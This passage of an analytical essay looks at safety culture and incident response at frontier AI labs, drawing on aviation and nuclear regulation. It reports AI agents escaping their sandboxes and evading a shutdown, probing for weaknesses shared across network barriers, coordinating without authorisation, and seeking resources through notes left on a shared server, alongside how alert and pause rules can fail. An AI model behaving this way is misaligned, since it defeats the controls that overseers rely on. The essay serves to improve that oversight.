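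*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on aviation and other hazardous industries to propose what incident reports on AI agents should contain. Existing databases of AI incidents rely mostly on public information, so they usually lack an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Under the proposal, developers would keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Investigators would then look for causes in how developers built the agent, the situation it faced, and its errors of understanding or judgement.

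An event at OpenAI on 12 May 2026 shows how investigating and reporting near misses could help. An agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note on the software server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The note did no harm, but an investigator could have asked why training included a task the agent couldn't complete, why agents shared credentials for the server, and what led the agent to ask others for help. A report to other labs about agents leaving notes on the server might also have prompted them to check their own servers.

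But these categories mostly describe the agent and its surroundings, and the on-call advice of 27 June doesn't fit easily into any of them. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model also has categories for poor supervision and organisational pressures. Anonymity would also be harder in AI, because only a few companies run hundreds of agents at once and readers could often guess which one had made a report. A trusted body would need to keep the details confidential, as NASA does, and companies would need assurance that an honest report would not become evidence in a lawsuit.

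### Stopping when nobody is sure

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, doubt is enough to pause an experiment, whereas the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing were expected to prove the danger. The rule might still not have stopped the run on 27 June, because OpenAI describes it as part of the system that monitors models' reasoning, and the June alert came from a network security tool. The responders had also traced the port sweep to OpenAI's own test, and could have recorded the alert as a false alarm. The rule needs to define a false alert as one where nothing crossed a boundary, so that a crossing counts whoever caused it. OpenAI plans a protocol that would help by setting responses to attempts to get around boundaries and to unauthorised coordination between agents.

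False alarms will also weaken the rule unless pausing causes little disruption. Suppose a lab gets 200 severe alerts a year, four of them real, and staff can clear 70 per cent of the false ones in time. They will pause 63 activities, 59 of them because of false alarms. After a few months, people may start to accept weaker evidence as conclusive proof that an alert is false. Letting paused runs keep their place in the queue would help too, as would rechecking a sample of the cleared alerts.

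The planned protocol also covers who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The approval rule might have mattered before the restart of 7 July, because a person who has to approve a restart can ask what the agents were doing before the shutdown and refuse if nobody knows.

### Engineers with nothing to launch

Anthropic tried to reduce production pressure more directly. As part of a security effort it began in April 2026, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from training models to working on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

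Moving the engineers meant they no longer had to choose each day between launching a feature and repairing a security fault. Under the exit criteria, going back to normal had to be justified, and a team that finished early had no reason to prolong the work. Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns hold back drift only while they last. A campaign that ends when a fault is gone should have a more lasting effect than one that ends on a set date, particularly if it changes a default. For example, Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone allows it.

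Exit criteria can only cover dangers that somebody thought to list, and this effort missed evaluations run by outsiders. Teams may also learn to meet only the wording of a criterion, much as the Ontario hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance. Anthropic's account omits the criteria and who decided that a team had met them, so an outsider can't judge from it how strict they were.

Several of the two companies' changes were still unfinished when they described them at the end of August.

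| Change | In place by the end of August 2026 | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause rule | Severe alerts page staff at any hour | Automatic shutdown when nobody answers a page |
| OpenAI's decision rights | A general plan for AI safety incidents | A protocol saying who may pause work or approve a restart |
| OpenAI's shutdown tools | Paged staff can end the experiment concerned | Tools to halt every evaluation of a given kind at once |
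| Anthropic's program for blocking escapes | Running in its own hacking evaluations and in riskier training | A newer version, which some paused training environments still need |
| Anthropic's independent review | A plan to work with METR | The review itself |

### Outsiders inside the lab

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He said Anthropic would bring in third-party evaluators, according to Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. The news agency ANI reported that these evaluators would be embedded in the company, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can see working practice that would never appear in a document prepared for visitors, including arguments about whether to stop a run.

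The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and limits how long they stay at one site, so that they don't become too close to its staff. Resident inspectors were at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years while acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Workers discovered the hole in March 2002, when only a thin steel lining still held back the pressure. The commission had suspected a related fault the previous autumn but let the plant run until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that it had wanted to spare the owner expense and had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before ordering a shutdown.

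Evaluators at an AI lab would be in a weaker position than resident inspectors, who work for the government and have a legal right to enter. By early October 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appeared to have published what its embedded evaluators may see, what they may publish or whether they can stop an experiment. OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak over his communications with METR makes written terms more urgent.

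The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include that staff can challenge decisions about risk, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys show that people are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on internal reports and does not retaliate against workers who take concerns about severe risks to the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused.

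These signs are sensible, and several are measurable. The code's main advantage over a public index is that a regulator can ask for the evidence. The EU's power to enforce the underlying law was due to begin in August 2026, and its AI Office does not appear to have published an assessment of any company's risk culture since then. A company could satisfy much of the list with a survey and a reporting channel, so the office would learn more by asking what happened to particular reports.

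### Running a lab like a nuclear plant

David Robinson, who criticised OpenAI's reliance on trial and error when he left, wants frontier labs to "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports" (quoted in People Matters), with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning so that an ordinary human error would not lead to disaster. He says the work requires "something much closer to perfection the first time", and that AI companies don't know how to achieve this "but other people do" (quoted in Drudge Retort).

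Engadget's headline, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, turned this into a call for regulation, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) emphasised safeguards. Robinson thought culture mattered more than specific rules or laws. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, puts more weight on the law. Tom's Hardware reported that he pointed to civil and criminal liability for the harm agents do, and said that if experiments have become unsafe "we have to shut the labs down". Liability gives a company a reason to be careful but doesn't specify what the person on call should do.

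Redundancy is probably the easiest practice to copy. If each of two barriers fails once in 100 runs and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 runs. If one failure in ten has a cause that defeats both, they fail together about once in 1,000. OpenAI now puts one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster, so one fault should not open both. But unlike a reactor part, an agent trained to find security flaws may search for a weakness that both sets share.

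Labs could also test their shutdown systems regularly, as nuclear operators do. OpenAI's shutdown in July missed one version of its escaped models.

American rules let nuclear operators run a new test without the regulator's prior approval if a written review shows that the test stays within the plant's existing safety analysis. A lab could similarly approve a class of evaluations once, with limits on the number of agents, their tools and their network access, and then review only the evaluations that exceed those limits. But a reactor's safety analysis is based on well-understood physics, and nobody can yet calculate what 1,200 agents will do together, so the first limits for a new model would be guesses and should be strict.

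Competition may be harder to overcome. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, though regulators and owners also changed many other things. Most of these companies had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping another plant, and an accident anywhere threatened them all. Frontier labs share the second reason to cooperate, but they also compete with one another.

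A commenter on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay about building a careful culture inside AI companies, warns that people tune out rules that seem pointless, and proposes separating the important rules from those that exist only to protect the organisation from blame. A lab that copied all of a nuclear plant's paperwork could end up with many of what Gouldner called mock rules.

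David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, describes broader obstacles in *Safety culture for AI is important*. People in AI don't agree on what the dangers are. Most serious risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others, so staff don't get the constant reminders that people near dangerous machinery do. Other industries reinforce their safety culture through checklists and drills for familiar hazards, but AI had few hazards suited to either. The field also took its norms from universities, where few people worry that their research could hurt anyone, and from start-ups that value speed. Companies had hired few people who cared about safety culture, and a group's established habits are hard to change.

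Some of this has changed since Manheim wrote in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic could point to real cases of agents leaving their sandboxes. This shared experience may make it easier to agree on at least one danger, though it could also draw attention away from others. Routine has also become easier to establish, because people can practise for escapes. Manheim suggested that red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, could help supply the missing routine. A research group could do this every week by releasing a harmless test agent without warning the person on call, then timing how long it takes someone to notice and stop it.
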